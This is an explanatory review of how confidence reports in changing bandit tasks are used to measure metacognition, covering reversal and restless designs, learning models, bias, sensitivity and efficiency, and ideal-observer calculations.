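# Confidence in changing bandit tasks as a measure of metacognition in people and language models

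## The basic ideas: changing bandits, confidence and metacognition

A changing bandit task is a learning experiment in which a player repeatedly chooses between options that pay out at random, and how well each one pays changes without warning. Psychologists use it to study how people learn when conditions change. Some versions also measure metacognition, the ability to judge the quality of one's own decisions. After each choice, the player reports how confident they are that it was the best one, and the experimenter compares these reports with the choices. Researchers have done this with people and, more recently, with language models.

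In *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026) had psychology students choose repeatedly between two slot machines on a screen. After each choice, and before seeing the payoff, the students rated their confidence on a scale from "this was a guess" to "very certain". One machine paid about 60 points on average and the other about 40, and these averages swapped every 18 to 22 trials. The students knew how often swaps came but got no signal when one happened. Suppose the left machine has paid well for a dozen trials. A player picks it, reports high confidence and gets 58 points. Some trials later the machines swap. The player picks left again, reports high confidence again and gets 43.

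### Stationary, restless and reversal bandits

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine, and each option in the task is called an arm. Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009), in *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, trace the problem to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1952. In the standard form, the player chooses a limited number of times from a fixed set of arms. Each arm pays out from a hidden distribution, and the player tries to collect as much as possible in total.

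A bandit is stationary if those hidden distributions stay the same throughout the task. An example is the horizon task, one of seven psychology experiments that Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) assembled in *CogBench* to test language models. The player sees four payoffs from two machines and then makes either one or six further choices, while each machine's average payoff stays the same.

The word "restless" has a more technical origin. Mathematicians who worked on bandits often thought of the arms as projects that a worker has to choose between, and they assumed that a project doesn't change while nobody works on it. This assumption makes some versions of the problem tractable. When later rewards count for less than earlier ones, one can compute a number for each project from that project alone, and the best policy is always to work on the project with the highest number. *Markovian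 restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review of this mathematics, credits Peter Whittle with first dropping the assumption and letting projects change while they rest. For a slot machine player, this means that what you learned about one arm can go out of date while you play another.

Psychologists borrowed the word "restless" and use it in a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, a restless bandit has arms whose payoffs drift continually. The best-known case is a four-armed task by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, which *A spiking Basal Ganglia model of synchrony, exploration and decision making* sets out in equations. The task has 300 trials, with payoffs between 0 and 100. After every trial, each arm's average payoff moves slightly back towards a fixed centre and also takes a small random step, so an arm that was poor early on may be the best one a hundred trials later.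 In the loose sense, any bandit with changing payoffs is restless. Yi and colleagues apply the word both to an environment with gradual drift and to one in which the payoff rates jump at hidden moments and hold steady in between.

In a reversal bandit, the better and worse arms swap places at intervals. The design comes from an older kind of experiment called reversal learning. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* describes a version with two options. The correct option brought reward and punishment in a ratio of 70 to 30, the other had the opposite ratio, and the two switched roles after 40 trials. Participants also rated their confidence.

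The two-armed task at the centre of the literature on confidence is a reversal bandit, although Coda-Forno and colleagues call it the "restless bandit task". Ershadmanesh and colleagues call it a "two-arm bandit task with reversals", which is more accurate because the arms' average rewards stay constant for about twenty trials and then swap, rather than drifting.

With four arms that drift independently, a bad payoff on one reveals nothing about the other three, so a player has to try them to find out how good they are. In the reversal task, the two machines always switch together, one getting better as the other gets worse. A player who understands this rule can infer from a run of bad payoffs on the left machine that the right one is now better, even after not trying it for fifteen trials. Findings about how people search among drifting arms therefore may not apply to the reversal task.

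### Exploration and exploitation

In every bandit task, the player has to balance exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best on present evidence, while exploration means choosing another arm to learn about it, at the risk of a worse payoff now. In a stationary bandit, it makes sense to explore for a while and then stay with the best arm. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* that in a changing bandit the player has to keep adjusting the balance, because a player who only exploits will miss the changes and one who explores too much will lose payoffs by leaving good arms.

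Yi and colleagues gave 27 people a series of 50-trial games with four arms. On every trial, there was a one-in-five chance that all the payoff rates would change. The players varied widely in how often they switched arms, and those who switched a moderate amount tended to earn more than those who switched very often or very rarely.

Exploration can be random or directed. In random exploration, variability in choosing leads a player away from the best-looking arm. In directed exploration, the player chooses an arm because they know little about it. Tuzsus and colleagues compared recurrent neural networks (networks that carry information forward from one step to the next) with 31 people on a drifting four-armed bandit. The people favoured arms they were uncertain about, but the networks did not. A two-armed task is less suited to studying directed exploration because there is only one other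 arm to explore.

### A simple model of learning and choice

To say anything precise about how players learn, researchers need a model of the learning. The one that Ershadmanesh and colleagues use for their main analysis is about as simple as such models get. It keeps one running estimate, Q, of what each machine pays. After every choice it corrects the estimate for the chosen machine:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α(reward − Q(old))

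The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the machine paid and the previous estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate. Suppose the estimate for the left machine is 50, the machine pays 70, and α is 0.3. The prediction error is 20, so the new estimate is 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 56. If α were 1, the new estimate would be 70 and earlier payoffs would have no effect on it, while if α were 0, the estimate would never change.

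A second rule, the softmax, turns the estimates into a choice:

P(left) = exp(β·Q(left)) / [exp(β·Q(left)) + exp(β·Q(right))]

Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how closely choices follow the estimates. If the estimates are 56 for the left machine and 44 for the right, the model chooses left with probability 0.77 when β is 0.1, almost every time when β is 0.5, and half the time when β is 0. Whether a given β is large depends on the units of the payoffs. Exploration under this rule is purely random. The model sometimes picks the machine with the lower estimate, more often when the two estimates are close.

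The model also shows why an agent's chance of being right varies from trial to trial in a changing world. Suppose its estimates are correct, at 60 for left and 40 for right, with α at 0.3 and β at 0.1. The model then picks the better machine with probability 0.88. Now the machines swap payoffs. For simplicity, assume that the model keeps choosing left and that left pays exactly 40 each time.

| Trial after the swap | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Chance of choosing the better machine (now right) |
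|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 40 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 44.8 | 40 | 0.38 |

The chance of a right choice falls from 0.88 to 0.12 in one step, although nothing about the agent has changed, and then climbs back slowly. The estimate for the right machine stays the same during these trials because the model updates only the machine it has played. Unless the model tries the right machine, its chance of choosing it can rise only towards 0.5. People can do better because they know that when one machine gets worse, the other gets better. When Ershadmanesh and colleagues added a term that moves the unchosen estimate in the opposite direction, along with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, the model matched their players' choices more closely.

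### The choice and the judgement about the choice

A confidence report is a judgement about a choice, separate from the choice itself, so a player may doubt a good choice or feel sure of a bad one. The judgement may rest on exactly the estimates that produced the choice, but it can also draw on other information, as when a player hits the wrong key and immediately knows it.

A choice in this task is right if the player picks the machine with the higher average payoff at that moment, and performance is the share of trials with a right choice. A choice can be right even if the other machine would have paid more on that trial. The player sees the payoffs but is never told whether a choice was right, so a confidence report has to be an inference from a noisy record.

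Decision confidence is how sure the agent is that the choice it just made was the best one. Value confidence is how sure the agent is of its estimate of what an arm pays. An agent can easily have one without the other. Someone who has played two machines two hundred times each, and found that they average 50 and 51, knows both values well but has little reason to be sure which is better. Someone who has played each machine once and received 75 and 20 can't estimate either average accurately but has fair reason to prefer the first. The scale in the opening example measures decision confidence.

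Exploration makes confidence reports harder to interpret. A player who tries the worse-looking machine to learn about it should report low confidence that it was the best one, and that low report is a sign of good insight. It is less certain that people actually report this way. Ershadmanesh and colleagues note that researchers still only partly understand how the trade-off between exploration and exploitation affects confidence.

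### Bias, sensitivity and efficiency

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the standard definitions of three properties of an agent's confidence. Metacognitive bias is the agent's general level of confidence, regardless of whether its choices are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence distinguishes correct choices from incorrect ones. Metacognitive efficiency is sensitivity relative to the level expected from the agent's performance.

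Two imaginary players show how bias and sensitivity differ. Anna picks the better machine on 60 trials out of 100. She says she is 90 per cent sure whenever she is right and 80 per cent sure whenever she is wrong. (These figures come from Fleming and Lau's example about a general knowledge quiz.) Her average confidence is 86 per cent, far above her accuracy of 60 per cent, so she is heavily overconfident. Ben is also right on 60 trials out of 100, but he says he is 60 per cent sure every time. His average confidence equals his accuracy, and in that sense he is unbiased.

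Yet Anna's reports are much more useful because, although biased, they are sensitive to whether she chose correctly. Setting aside every trial on which she reported less than 85 per cent confidence would catch all 40 of her mistakes and none of her right choices. Ben's reports are unbiased but insensitive. They are the same for right and wrong choices, so they can't be used to find his mistakes.

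We can call Anna overconfident only because she reports probabilities, which we can compare with her actual success rate. A rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. We can still compare people's average ratings, and *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) defines bias this way. Rahnev also points out that people can choose to keep to the high or low end of a scale, and gives this as a reason to want measures of metacognitive ability that don't depend on that choice. If Anna lowered every report by 20 percentage points, most of her overconfidence would disappear, but her reports would distinguish right choices from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

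Efficiency is the hardest of these ideas, and it is needed because sensitivity depends on performance. A player who chooses at random between two machines will be right half the time by luck, and Fleming and Lau observe that nobody could tell such successes from the failures by introspection. The player's sensitivity will be zero, but that doesn't mean the player lacks insight, since there was nothing to have insight into. Similarly, a player facing machines that average 49 and 51 will show less sensitivity than one facing machines that average 40 and 60. To compare their insight fairly, we have to compare each player's sensitivity with what could be expected given the quality of their choices.

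The same problem affects the interpretation of a famous result by David Dunning and Justin Kruger. They found that the people who did worst on a test also misjudged their own performance the most, and concluded that incompetence leaves people unable to notice it. Fleming and Lau suggest a simpler explanation, that people who perform worse may have less information to judge themselves by, so their self-assessments would be noisier even if their metacognition were as efficient as anyone's. A single overall self-rating cannot distinguish between these explanations, but confidence reports on many separate trials might.

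How far a measure of metacognitive ability should be independent of task difficulty is debatable. Rahnev argues that there is little reason to think someone's metacognitive ability changes when the experimenter lowers the contrast of an image. But if the experimenter makes the task harder by giving the person something else to remember at the same time, the ability itself may decline, and a measure that ignored the decline would miss a real change.

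Experimenters can hold the contrast constant in a perception experiment. Ershadmanesh and colleagues stress that a changing bandit does not allow this kind of control, because the difficulty varies at the start, while the player is still ignorant of the payoffs, and again after every change. A single performance score for a whole session therefore mixes easy stretches with hard ones. Mistakes are more common just after a change than later, so a player who reports low confidence after any run of poor payoffs, and high confidence once payoffs have settled, will separate right choices from wrong ones fairly well over the session, even if they could not tell a good choice from a bad one within either stretch.

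## Setting up the task

Sixty first-year students at KU Leuven in Belgium played the slot machine game of Ershadmanesh and colleagues for course credit. They played on their own computers and were told to win as much virtual money as they could. The three highest scorers won a gift voucher. *Meta-cognitive Efficiency in Learned Value-based Choice* (Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues, 2023), a short conference paper on the same task, reports that everyone had the same set of payoffs, shuffled into a different order for each player, so nobody had more generous machines than anybody else.

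Each student played an easier and a harder condition of 400 trials each, between 12 hours and three days apart. Some started with the easier condition and others with the harder. The machines' average payoffs were the same in both conditions, but individual payoffs varied more around those averages in the harder one. The students picked the better machine on 86 per cent of trials in the easier condition and 78 per cent in the harder one.

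The 2026 article is inconsistent about how the trials were grouped. The results section gives 8 blocks per condition, but the methods section gives 20 blocks of 18 to 22 trials. Twenty fits if a block is a stretch between two swaps, since 20 stretches of about 20 trials make 400, and the 2023 paper has the same number. Eight blocks would each be 50 trials long. Perhaps the program paused for a rest every 50 trials, but the article includes no explanation.

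They kept 54 of the 60 students, dropping those whose choices looked like guessing. Their test was a chi-square test, which compares the observed numbers of right and wrong choices (O) with the numbers expected from a coin toss (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With 400 trials, E is 200 for both right and wrong choices. A student had to reach a value above 3.841, which takes at least 220 right choices, or 55 per cent. Six students failed. The test makes sense for a whole condition, which is how the authors describe it in one place, but elsewhere they say these six were at chance in at least one "block". That can hardly mean a stretch of 20 trials, because a student would then need 15 right choices out of 20 in every stretch, and one who averages 78 per cent would almost certainly miss that somewhere. The 2023 analysis included all sixty students, so its figures describe a slightly different group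 from the 2026 figures.

### Variance or standard deviation

A second ambiguity, about the spread of the payoffs, matters more. Ershadmanesh and colleagues write the payoffs of the easier condition as N(40,8) and N(60,8), and those of the harder one as N(40,16) and N(60,16). N stands for the normal distribution, or bell curve, and the first number is its average. The second number measures its spread, but some writers use the variance and others use its square root, the standard deviation. Ershadmanesh and colleagues call 8 and 16 variances.

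One way to see how much this matters is to work out how far the two machines' bell curves overlap. The midpoint between the averages is 50, which is 10 points from each, so the shared area is

overlap = 2Φ(−10 / SD)

where SD is the standard deviation and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Half of the overlap is the chance of a misleading payoff, one that falls on the wrong side of 50.

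| Reading | SD | Overlap | Chance of a misleading payoff | Score of a simple stay-or-switch rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 is a standard deviation | 8 | 21% | 10.6% | 85% |
| 16 is a standard deviation | 16 | 53% | 26.6% | 71% |
| 8 is a variance | 2.8 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 95% |
| 16 is a variance | 4 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 94% |

The last column is for an imaginary player who stays with a machine after a payoff above 50 and otherwise changes to the other one. With swaps every 20 trials, this player is right on 19 of every 20 trials, except when the payoff just before a trial was misleading. The remaining trial is the first after a swap, when the player is right only if the previous payoff was misleading.

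The values 8 and 16 are very probably standard deviations, although they are labelled as variances. If they were variances, the harder condition would be barely harder, and the students, at 86 and 78 per cent, would have done much worse than a rule that requires remembering only the last payoff. With standard deviations of 8 and 16, the students roughly matched the rule in the easier condition and beat it in the harder one, as one would expect of people who take several payoffs into account. The mistake would also be easy to make, because random-number functions in common programming languages take the standard deviation.

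Anyone who reruns the task from the printed description has to decide whether 8 is the standard deviation or the variance, because the two readings give different experiments. Suppose a player has been sure of the left machine and now gets 43 points from it. With a standard deviation of 8, a payoff of 43 is about nine times as likely from a machine that averages 40 as from one that averages 60. If the player believes there is a one in twenty chance of a swap on any trial, the probability that one has just happened is about 32 per cent. The player should stay, but with less confidence than before. With a variance of 8, the payoff is about 40 million times as likely from the worse machine, so the player can be almost certain that a swap has happened. An attentive player could then be nearly certain on almost every trial, which would leave little variation in confidence to measure.

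### Swaps or drift, announced or not

Swaps suit the study of confidence because they happen at a definite moment. The experimenter can line up all the swaps in a session and average over them to see how accuracy and confidence drop and recover. *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* does this for 33 people in another reversal task. It plots accuracy and confidence trial by trial around each reversal and fits a curve to the recovery in accuracy, with one parameter for how quickly people changed over and another for the accuracy they finally reached.

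A drifting bandit has no sudden reversal. One arm gradually overtakes another, and near the crossing their rewards are almost equal. A player who picks the slightly worse arm there has made a mistake by the usual definition, but loses almost nothing and has good reason to be unsure. In the reversal task, by contrast, the gap between the machines is always 20 points. Drift creates a constant need to explore, which is why Tuzsus and colleagues chose it for their comparison of people and networks.

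The experimenter also has to decide what to tell the players. Ershadmanesh and colleagues announced the interval between swaps but not the swaps themselves. If they had not mentioned swaps, a player who stayed confident for several trials after one would have been reasoning sensibly from a false belief, and a poor score would have reflected the instructions more than the player's insight. Players would not have had to infer when a swap had happened if the experimenters had signalled each one.

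Players who are told the interval can count trials, which is a drawback. If they know that a swap always comes between the 18th and 22nd trial of a stretch, they can change machines without having seen a single bad payoff. The players seem to have used this knowledge. Ershadmanesh and colleagues fitted a model that combines simple learning with a belief about how long stretches last, and its estimate of the length each player believed in was on average within one trial of the true 20. This is an inference from the model, and not everyone can have been counting, because the longest run of identical choices in the data was 68 trials, which spans at least three swaps.

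A vaguer announcement avoids the problem. Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, told 48 people only that the environment was unstable and that they might need to adjust their strategies. Half of the pairs of options then reversed once, in the middle of the task. Counting could not help these players, but the task produced only one reversal per affected pair, compared with about nineteen per condition in the Leuven design.

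### What counts as a correct choice

Ershadmanesh and colleagues count a choice as correct if the player picks the machine with the higher average at that moment. The experimenter can apply this definition without any theory of how the player learns. But on the first trial after a swap, a player who sticks with the machine that was better until then is marked wrong, despite having every reason to choose it. A student who is right on 86 per cent of 400 trials makes 56 mistakes, and up to 19 of them, about a third, may be of this kind. A player with excellent judgement would be confident on these trials and wrong, so even ideal confidence reports can't perfectly separate right choices from wrong ones in this task.

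One could instead judge a choice by the evidence the player had. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* (Boldt, Blundell and De Martino, 2019) counts a choice as an error if the chosen arm has the lower average payoff so far. This works because each arm's payoff distribution in that task stays the same within a block. When the distributions change, old payoffs should count for less than recent ones, and the experimenter would have to decide how much less. The definition of an error would then depend on a model of learning.

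A third option is to score choices by their long-run payoff. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks give $100 per card, but their penalties lead to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two give only $50 per card but lead to a net gain of $250 over ten cards. Zapata, Comay and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity on the Iowa Gambling Task*, had players rate how confident they were that they had made a good choice, and scored a choice as correct if it came from one of the two profitable decks. One of the losing decks has rare, large penalties, and most of its cards beat any card from the profitable decks, so someone thinking only of the next card might well disagree with the scoring.

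Exploring a little-known arm of a bandit may be a mistake if only the next payoff matters, but a good choice if many more payoffs will follow. Solopchuk and Dayan (2025), in *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, tested whether people's confidence reflects this difference. They expected people who gave up an immediate gain to learn about an arm to have low confidence that their choice was better for the next payoff, but high confidence that it was better for the total.

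Across two experiments, 250 people each played 112 games of the horizon task. Each game began with four payoffs from two machines, followed by either one or six free choices. Either each machine gave two of the opening payoffs, or one gave three and the other gave one, so players knew less about the second machine. In games with six free choices, players gave two confidence ratings after the first free choice by placing a single point in a square. One axis measured confidence that the choice would bring the higher immediate payoff, and the other measured confidence that it would bring the higher total over the six choices. To encourage exploration, the experimenters counted a payoff towards the player's score only if the chosen machine had paid more than the other on that turn.

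As expected, players picked the less-known machine more often when they had six choices ahead of them than when they had one. Their confidence also varied with whether the machine they chose had the lower average so far and whether it was the less-known one. But the predicted difference between the two ratings did not appear.

The most direct test of this null result uses only the games in which a player chose a machine that was both less known and worse on average so far. In the first experiment, the difference between the ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), and the data were less than twice as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one, which is too weak to count as evidence by the authors' own convention. In the second experiment, the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference. The authors also fitted a model of choice to the two sets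 of ratings, to see whether a machine being less known added more to confidence about the total than to the other rating. The data were about ten times as likely if it did not in the first experiment, and seven times in the second. Together, these results are fair evidence against a sizeable effect, but a small one remains possible.

Solopchuk and Dayan doubt that players misunderstood the questions, because they had piloted the wording and given a real-life example. They also found no sign that a subgroup of players showed the effect. They think it more likely that people explore without realising it. When they asked the 100 players of the second experiment about their strategies, only six mentioned anything about seeking information. If people do explore without realising it, rewording the confidence question won't reveal whether a choice was exploratory, because most players couldn't say.

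This problem is smaller in the reversal task, at least for players who use the announced rule. Since one machine is always good when the other is bad, both are equally informative. A payoff of 43 from the left machine is as strong a sign that the right one is better as a payoff of 57 from the right machine. These players learn nothing extra by testing the machine that looks worse, so the best choice for the next payoff is also the best for the total. Someone who keeps a separate estimate for each machine, as the simple learning model does, still has a reason to explore.

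### Asking for confidence

Ershadmanesh and colleagues collected the confidence rating before showing the payoff, as did Boldt, Zapata and their colleagues. A payoff gives the player evidence that they did not have when choosing. If 8 and 16 are standard deviations, the worse machine pays more than 50 points about one time in ten in the easier condition and more than one time in four in the harder one. A player asked after such a payoff would probably report high confidence in a wrong choice, so the rating would reflect luck as well as insight.

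Researchers also need to choose the ends of the scale carefully. In the Leuven task the lowest possible answer is "this was a guess", so a player who knowingly picks the worse machine, or notices a slip of the finger, has no way to report it. Boldt and colleagues saw this limitation in their own scale and relabelled its lower end "low confidence" for an experiment in which they expected more exploration. But earlier research had found that when a scale runs down to certain error, people's answers in the lower half are noisy. Solopchuk and Dayan's first experiment used a scale from 0 ("confident mistake") to 100 ("certain"), and their second started at 50 ("guessing"). Ratings on the shorter scale matched accuracy better.

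The experimenter can let players bet on their choices instead of asking for a rating. Psychologists call this post-decision wagering. A player with insight should bet high after right choices and low after wrong ones. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure awareness, lists the arguments for this method: money motivates people to reveal what they know, and they find betting more natural than describing their state of mind.

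But a bet also depends on how people feel about winning and losing. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, varied the size of the bets separately from the visibility of the images people judged, and found that bet size affected how readily people bet high even when the images were equally visible. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, which reports three experiments on guessing between two options, players who placed bets raised them after a losing streak, whereas those who rated their confidence generally gave higher ratings after wins. In a reversal task, a swap usually brings a run of poor payoffs, so players who bet more after losses would raise their stakes just when they were most likely to be wrong.

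Experimenters can reward honest ratings without letting people choose a stake by using a method called matching probability. The player states the chance that the choice was right, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 100 per cent. If the number is lower than the stated chance, the player wins a prize if the choice was right. If it is higher, the player gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the number drawn. Exaggerating can lower the player's chance of winning. For example, if someone whose real chance is 70 per cent says 90 and the number drawn is 80, they have a 70 per cent chance of winning instead of an 80 per cent one. Lebreton and colleagues used plain ratings in one experiment and matching probability in another. In both, people learned about equally well to win money and to avoid losing it, but were less confident when avoiding losses.

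This agreement suggests that plain ratings are good enough for many purposes. They also have a practical advantage in the reversal task, which has to hide whether players chose the better machine. An immediate prize for accurate confidence would reveal this, so experimenters would have to delay payment until the end of the session.

### Number of trials and careless answers

Long sessions are useful mainly because they contain more mistakes, and testing whether confidence is lower on wrong choices requires enough wrong choices to compare. At 86 per cent correct, 400 trials contain about 56 mistakes. The version that Coda-Forno and colleagues made for language models has about 80 trials, which would contain about 11 mistakes at the same accuracy. Some measures need especially many trials, and the one that Ershadmanesh and colleagues propose needs a few hundred to give a stable estimate.

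People who have to give several hundred ratings may also be tempted to stop thinking about them. Zapata and colleagues excluded anyone who gave the same rating on more than 85 per cent of trials. They excluded 18 of the 63 people who played online but only 3 of the 50 who played in the laboratory, although each person played only 100 trials. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the difference in exclusions suggests that supervision matters, and the Leuven students played unsupervised for much longer.

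A rule of this kind is based on the ratings, while the chi-square test of Ershadmanesh and colleagues is based only on the choices. Solopchuk and Dayan used both kinds of rule, requiring more than 65 per cent accuracy in the short games and a minimum of variation in the ratings. Filtering on the ratings is risky because a person who gives the same answer every time may be clicking through the task or may have no idea which choices were good. Excluding people who have no idea makes the remaining group look more insightful than people in general. Zapata and colleagues repeated their online analysis with everyone included and got the same results, a check that requires no new data.

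## How people arrive at their confidence

Psychologists often compare people's confidence with that of an ideal observer, an imaginary player who knows how the task works and weighs every payoff exactly by the rules of probability. In the reversal task of Ershadmanesh and colleagues, this player would know that the machines average 40 and 60 points, and how widely payoffs vary around those averages. It would only have to infer which machine is currently better. Its decision confidence would be the probability that it had picked that machine.

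### What an ideal observer would report

Suppose the observer is 95 per cent sure that the left machine is the better one, chooses it and gets 45 points. This is closer to 40 than to 60, so it counts against the left machine. Bayes' rule determines by how much. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, and a belief of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. For machines that average 40 and 60, it comes to

new odds = old odds × exp[20 × (payoff − 50) / SD²]

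where SD is the standard deviation of the payoffs. If it is 8, a payoff of 45 is 4.8 times as likely from the worse machine as from the better one. The odds drop from 19 to about 4, which is a belief of 0.80.

Suppose the machines also have a 1 in 20 chance of swapping before each new choice. The left machine will be the better one next time if it is better now and they don't swap, or if it is worse now and they do. The probability of this is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. With a standard deviation of 16, the same payoff is much weaker evidence about which machine is better.

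| | SD of 8 (easier condition) | SD of 16 (harder condition) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the choice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| How much likelier 45 points are from the worse machine | 4.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Belief after the payoff | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Belief before the next choice | 0.77 | 0.885 |

A typical payoff from the worse machine, 40 points, has a bigger effect. In the easier condition, one such payoff lowers the observer's belief from 0.95 to 0.46, so they should change machines at once. In the harder condition, four in a row lower it to 0.86, 0.71, 0.53 and then 0.35. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore make about four wrong choices after a swap in the harder condition, each with less confidence than the last.

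The constant 1-in-20 chance of a swap is a simplification, and it means the observer can never start a trial more than 95 per cent sure. An observer who counted trials and used the announced interval of 18 to 22 could be almost certain in the middle of a stretch, when no swap is possible, and could ignore a payoff of 45. Towards the end of the stretch, the same observer should become less sure even after good payoffs. If all five lengths are equally likely, the chance of a swap is 1 in 5 after the 18th trial and 1 in 4 after the 19th, rising to certainty after the 22nd.

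### How sure people are of what a machine pays

Real players don't start out knowing what the machines pay. Boldt and colleagues measured both value confidence and decision confidence in the same people as they learned. Their first experiment had 21 players and 600 trials, split into blocks of 20 to 60 trials, with a new pair of machines in each block. On three quarters of the trials, players watched one of the two machines pay out, supposedly to somebody else who was gambling. They then marked a point on a grid to show their estimate of the machine's average payoff on one axis and their confidence in that estimate (value confidence) on the other. On the remaining trials, they chose a machine themselves and rated their confidence in the choice (decision confidence).

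The average error in people's estimates fell from 11 points in the first half of a block to 8 in the second, and their value confidence rose. But value confidence also tended to drop after a surprising payoff, and the drop was larger the further the payoff was from the player's estimate. This held for 20 of the 21 players. Boldt and colleagues considered this un-Bayesian because, they argued, every payoff is additional evidence and should make a Bayesian learner's estimate more precise, however surprising the payoff is.

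Their argument is right for a learner who already knows how widely the payoffs vary, but one who must also estimate that spread may take an unusual payoff as a sign that the machine is more erratic than it seemed, and so become less sure of its average. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2026), in *Confidence phenotypes*, fitted a Bayesian model that estimates both the average and the spread to the same ratings. It did better than simpler rules, such as one in which confidence grows with the square root of the number of payoffs seen, and they estimated that it best described about 60 per cent of people. Adding an explicit penalty for surprise did not improve the fit.

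Comay and colleagues then analyzed two experiments by Quandt and colleagues (2022), with about 60 people in each. Participants saw a hundred payoffs from one option in quick succession, estimated the average and rated their confidence. Payoffs varied much more for some options than for others, with standard deviations from 5 to 40, and people were less confident when payoffs varied more. A rule that only counts payoffs can't explain this, since the count was always a hundred. The Bayesian model clearly performed best in both experiments.

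One of the models that lost to the Bayesian model was a simple rule that keeps a running record of how much payoffs vary. When Comay and colleagues simulated data to check whether their method could tell the models apart, it confused this rule with the Bayesian model 81 per cent of the time. The ratings therefore show that people take this variation into account, but they are weaker evidence that people do so in the way Bayes' rule requires.

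In a changing bandit, a drop in confidence after a surprise needs no special explanation. The ideal observer knew the scatter exactly, but the payoff of 45 still lowered its confidence because that payoff was a sign that the machines might have swapped.

### Unsure players explore more

In Boldt and colleagues' second experiment, 30 new players chose between two machines on three quarters of the trials. On the rest, they rated both machines without seeing any payoffs. A choice counted as exploration if the player picked the machine they had valued lower in their most recent ratings. Players explored on 22 per cent of choices, compared with 13 per cent in the first experiment, where they could learn about both machines by watching.

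Players explored more when they were unsure of the value of the machine they rated higher. For a typical gap between the two rated values, one standard deviation more confidence in that machine's value cut the odds of exploring by about 45 per cent. Confidence in the other machine's value made no reliable difference on its own. Players thus seem to have explored because they doubted the value of the machine they rated higher, rather than because they knew little about the other one.

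Some choices counted as exploration may have been changes of mind. Players had typically last rated the machines a few trials before they chose, and a player who is unsure of the values changes their mind easily. Someone who rated the left machine higher, then saw it pay badly and switched to the right one, would count as exploring even though they were choosing the machine they now thought was best. Such cases should be most common when value confidence is low, so they could produce at least part of the effect.

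Comay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without using ratings of value. In their softmax model of choice, the inverse temperature rises with overall value confidence, which they defined as the inverse of the combined uncertainty about the two machines. This model fitted choices better than one with a fixed inverse temperature in three data sets: Boldt and colleagues' second experiment and two new experiments with 29 and 30 students. The models differed most towards the end of a block, when people knew the machines well and exploited more. Because the model pools the uncertainty about both machines, it can't show whether doubt about one matters more than doubt about the other.

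Payoffs stayed the same within each block of these experiments, but *Decision Confidence and Outcome Variability Optimally Regulate Separate Aspects of Hyperparameter Setting* (Desender and Verguts, 2024) used a two-armed bandit with change points and asked people how confident they were in their decisions. When people had little confidence in one choice, their next choice tended to be more random. Desender and Verguts calculate that this raises earnings, because it leads to more exploration soon after a change, when the option people had preferred may no longer be the best.

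*Confidence and psychosis* reports a related result from a task with sudden reversals. People adjusted both their choices and their learning to their level of confidence, which the paper inferred with a model. In the best-fitting version of the model, confidence was a running record of how good recent outcomes had been, separate from the value estimates that guided choices. Because people did not report this confidence themselves, the result is weaker evidence about ratings than the results of Desender and Verguts.

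### How sure people are of a choice

In an ordinary bandit, an ideal observer can work out decision confidence from the two value estimates and the uncertainty of each:

P(correct) = Φ[(estimate for chosen − estimate for other) / √(SD²chosen + SD²other)]

Each SD measures how unsure the observer is of a machine's average payoff, rather than how much individual payoffs vary. The table shows the confidence the observer should report as estimates of 60 and 50 for the two machines become more precise.

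| Uncertainty about each average (SD) | Confidence after choosing the machine estimated at 60 | Confidence after choosing the machine estimated at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As learning goes on, confidence should rise on right choices and fall on wrong ones. Early in a block, a player may choose wrongly because the payoffs so far have been misleading. Late in a block, most mistakes go against the player's own estimates, because the player is exploring or has slipped, and an ideal observer would know it. On a plot of confidence against the amount of evidence, the lines for right and wrong choices spread apart in what researchers call the folded-X pattern.

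The table also shows why value confidence should affect decision confidence. In Boldt and colleagues' first experiment, people were more confident in a choice when they had rated the chosen machine high and the other one low. They were also more confident when they were sure of either value. Confidence in the chosen machine's value mattered about as much as the value itself. An ideal observer that chose the machine with the higher estimate would show much the same pattern, so these results are not evidence of poor reasoning.

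Comay and colleagues compared people's confidence ratings with the formula for P(correct), using the same three datasets they had used for choices. The formula's predictions correlated well with confidence on right choices (0.87) and less well on wrong ones (0.74), where people were more confident than the formula predicted.

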